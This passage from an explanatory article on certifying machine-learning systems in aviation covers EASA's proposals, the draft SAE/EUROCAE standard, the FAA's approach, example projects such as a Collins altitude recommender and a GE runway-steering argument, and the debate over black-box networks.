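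Much therefore depends on how well developers write the ODD. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the ODD also has to guide how developers select, collect and prepare the data. An omission can carry over into every later step. If nobody lists side markings as a condition, nobody has a reason to check whether the training images include them, and the test set will probably have the same gap.

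EASA's wording on unfamiliar inputs is broad. The agency defines learning assurance partly as evidence that a network has "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the concept papers, objectives LM-02 and LM-05 require developers to choose performance measures and test against them on independent data that reflect operating conditions. Objective LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds". EASA told Halldale that the NPA also addresses "behaviour when exposed to data outside the intended operational domain". That would cover fog for a daylight network, but not the painted strip, which can easily be inside the ODD.

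The stability requirement is more demanding. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA wants evidence that a network is stable and robust across its entire ODD, including edge cases (one condition at an unusual value) and corner cases (several at once). The ODD of the runway detector described earlier limits six quantities, such as distance and roll. The lowest and highest values of each give 64 combinations, so covering them all for 79 runways would take only 5,056 rendered images. But worn paint and odd shadows have no such limits to combine. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* concludes that statistical testing alone cannot meet the objectives.

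After approval, organisations would have to track measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records for investigators. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise the guidance as also requiring that environmental conditions be supervised during operation and checked against the training distribution. A developer could meet both requirements and still let most errors through. On ordinary landing images, the two monitors of this kind tested on the runway detector did barely better than rejecting images at random. Tracking performance in service also requires a way to determine the right answer afterwards, such as a GPS recording, because a silent failure leaves no fault report.

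### What the first proposal leaves for later

The NPA covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system could be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. That ban would exclude the F-15 networks whose weights changed in flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. They add that a component's level is not lowered just because it is part of a larger system, so pairing a network with a monitor and backup, as in ASTM F3269, does not automatically bring it within the limit.

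*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also criticises the NPA for not specifying how to tell whether the document governing an AI system is complete. A reviewer who checks only what developers wrote down cannot notice what they forgot, which is also why a gap in the ODD matters.

EASA's proposed third concept paper, published in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic (EASA, 2026). It also adds Level 3, called advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be elsewhere or absent. Reinforcement learning needs different evidence because it has no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect. The network's own actions determine which situations it trains on, so reviewers would have to ask whether the simulator and the scoring rule represent real flight.

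None of this was final by autumn 2026. Comments on the third concept paper closed on 12 August. Comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March, but EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, which would apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation, was still to come. It had been planned for 2026, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025).

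### A joint standard that is still a draft

Manufacturers want one set of requirements that both Europe and the United States accept, as both accept DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on this since 2019. In 2021 it published an analysis of why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI, and it is now writing a new standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe).

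The first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. A separate report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning with fixed weights, up to level C. Developers will still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and if the result is level A or B, they can't use it. The committee expects to cover more kinds of machine learning in a second issue.

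Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that the draft focuses on the development process instead of the finished network. Underspecification partly supports this concern, because an audit of the process would pass or fail every copy of a network together, even if the copies behaved differently on altered images. But evaluating each finished network would reveal those differences only if the evaluation included altered images.

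The FAA has told industry that it wants evidence on six characteristics of a trained network: its precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and coverage of the valid inputs by data. It classes the network's outputs as intended behaviour if the inputs are inside the operational design domain (ODD), and as unintended otherwise. This division is awkward because a network can behave in ways nobody intended well inside its ODD, for example by following a painted strip on a clear day.

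### Starting where failure matters less

EASA has tried to write general guidance before the first approvals, while the FAA has preferred to learn from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance as a set of seven principles. These include using existing safety processes wherever they work and industry standards where possible. The principles also call for starting with low-risk uses and with "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, rather than "learning" ones. Another principle is to avoid treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the designers.

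The clearest example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. (Cofer, one of the three authors who describe it, works for Collins.) It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose this function because a bad recommendation has only minor consequences (level D) and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain (ODD), the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, a document for settling certification questions on a particular project.

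This is real progress, but we can learn little from it about networks that use cameras. When the original algorithm can still supply the right answer for any input, developers can generate as many labelled examples as they like and look for cases where the network disagrees, as engineers did with the ACAS Xu tables, but no algorithm can do this for every possible picture of a runway. Level D also requires no set amount of code coverage, so the project avoided one of the DO-178C requirements that fit neural networks worst.

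### An argument for a level A system

An FAA research report from July 2026 covers a much harder case, a hypothetical system for steering an aircraft after touchdown. Engineers at GE wrote the report, and the FAA states that it is not agency policy. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centreline, and a flight management system and autopilot use these estimates to steer.

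The argument is built on "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards don't suit. A product has to possess three of them:

- Intent means that the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete.
- Correctness means that the system does what the description requires in all foreseeable operating conditions.
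- Innocuity means that anything else in the system has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Each property has its own argument, with a claim supported by premises that each need evidence. The GE engineers assessed failures of the whole system, the image-processing subsystem, and the network inside that subsystem. They then wrote requirements at several levels, including one for the flight management system, which receives the network's output. A requirement on that system can limit the harm from a wrong estimate without anyone having to explain how the network produced it.

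The painted strip shows how much the arguments depend on their premises. The intent argument could succeed with a requirement to measure from the centreline on every permitted runway. The correctness argument would then need evidence that the network does so on runways with side strips, but only if someone had foreseen them. Innocuity is harder still to show, because reviewers can often find and remove ordinary code that no requirement calls for, but a network's dependence on side strips may involve the same weights as its measurement of the centreline.

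The report's assumptions also limit what it can establish. The engineers assumed level A to test their arguments rigorously, and they covered only networks trained by supervised learning. They considered one scenario in which a person can override the autopilot and another with no person and an autopilot already certified for fully autonomous landing. They describe the results as promising but say the approach needs more work to be robust and practical.

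### Which requirements have a method of proof

A requirement can be clear even when no one knows how to show that a system meets it. EASA has acknowledged in its research that several areas of the concept papers need further work to identify efficient and practicable means of compliance. The last column of this table contains judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not official classifications.

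| What developers have to show | Available method | How settled it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The approved weights are the ones on the aircraft | Ordinary version control | Settled |
| The network behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as in training | Run both versions on the same inputs | Mostly settled |
| The test data are independent of the training data | Records and a split by airport | Mostly settled |
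| The average error is low enough inside the ODD | Statistics from a test set | Settled only if the data are representative |
| The data are complete and representative | Coverage of numerical ranges | A goal for camera images |
| Small changes to the input have little effect | Mathematical proof around chosen inputs | Partly settled, but not across a whole ODD |
| Error on unseen inputs has a useful upper limit | Generalisation bounds | A goal for large networks |
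| The system recognises inputs it will get wrong | Monitors | A goal |

The unsettled rows largely match the subjects of EASA's research project on machine-learning approval, which are generalisation, completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness (EASA, 2026). These requirements also matter most for distribution shift. The settled ones mainly ensure that the network on the aircraft is the one that developers tested.

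A way of showing that data is complete may work for one system but not another. For the Collins function, "complete data" could mean examples across every permitted range of its inputs. Developers cannot cover camera images this way, even the tiny ones in some taxiing studies. They have to argue instead that the data covers the necessary kinds of scene, and there is no agreed list of those.

### Can a system be safe if nobody can follow its reasoning?

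The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations, rejects "black box" systems for safety-critical uses, meaning systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. It told Halldale that after a failure, investigators need to be able to examine how the system works, and that engineers need the same access to improve it. It also warned that an AI system may stop giving answers at the limits of its ODD, or make them up without alerting the crew. It holds that people must remain the only decision-makers, and that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system.

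Developers and standards committees generally put more weight on measured performance and on the system around the network. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds and accepting a defined amount of error. They rely on the level C limit, whole-system requirements and a ban on learning in service to contain the network's possible behavior. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that where full insight into a network is impossible, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

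The F-15 flights support part of each position. Engineers could inspect the weights, which is the kind of access the pilots want, and this helped them explain the oscillation afterwards but did not prevent it. An explanation can also be accurate without revealing the error, as when a monitor correctly reports that it has found runway edges in an image while the network measures from the wrong line.

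Existing standards expect a link from requirements to code, but neural networks lack this link. Applying those standards literally to AI would keep large neural networks that process camera images out of most safety-critical functions. That may be reasonable where satellite navigation or a radio landing aid can do the job. The loss would be greater where nothing else can, such as in detecting an obstacle that transmits no signal.

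Keeping a person in charge does not remove the problem either, because the pilot may have too little time to act, as in the wet-runway example. EASA agrees that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks that the person have a realistic role, with training, alerts and a way to take over. But EASA's Level 2 allows a system to make decisions under supervision, while the pilots' association objects to giving AI even limited operational authority.

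For now, the pilots have the stronger argument at levels A and B, since even the developers' draft standard excludes neural networks there. At level D, the Collins project suggests that performance evidence can be enough when a wrong output does little harm. The argument will probably matter first at level C, because the draft standard allows networks there and several of the requirements in the table still lack a settled method.

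### Military aircraft

Military approval follows a separate route. Squire Patton Boggs' *Why are product conformity regimes relevant to high risk AI systems* notes that the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems for military, defence or national security purposes. Armed forces generally approve their own aircraft, and they can accept risks for a test crew or an uncrewed jet that a civil regulator would not accept for passengers. The X-62A team could therefore retrain its software and fly the new version the next morning. EASA's proposal would require a civil developer to put each retrained network through a controlled, documented change process before it flew in service.
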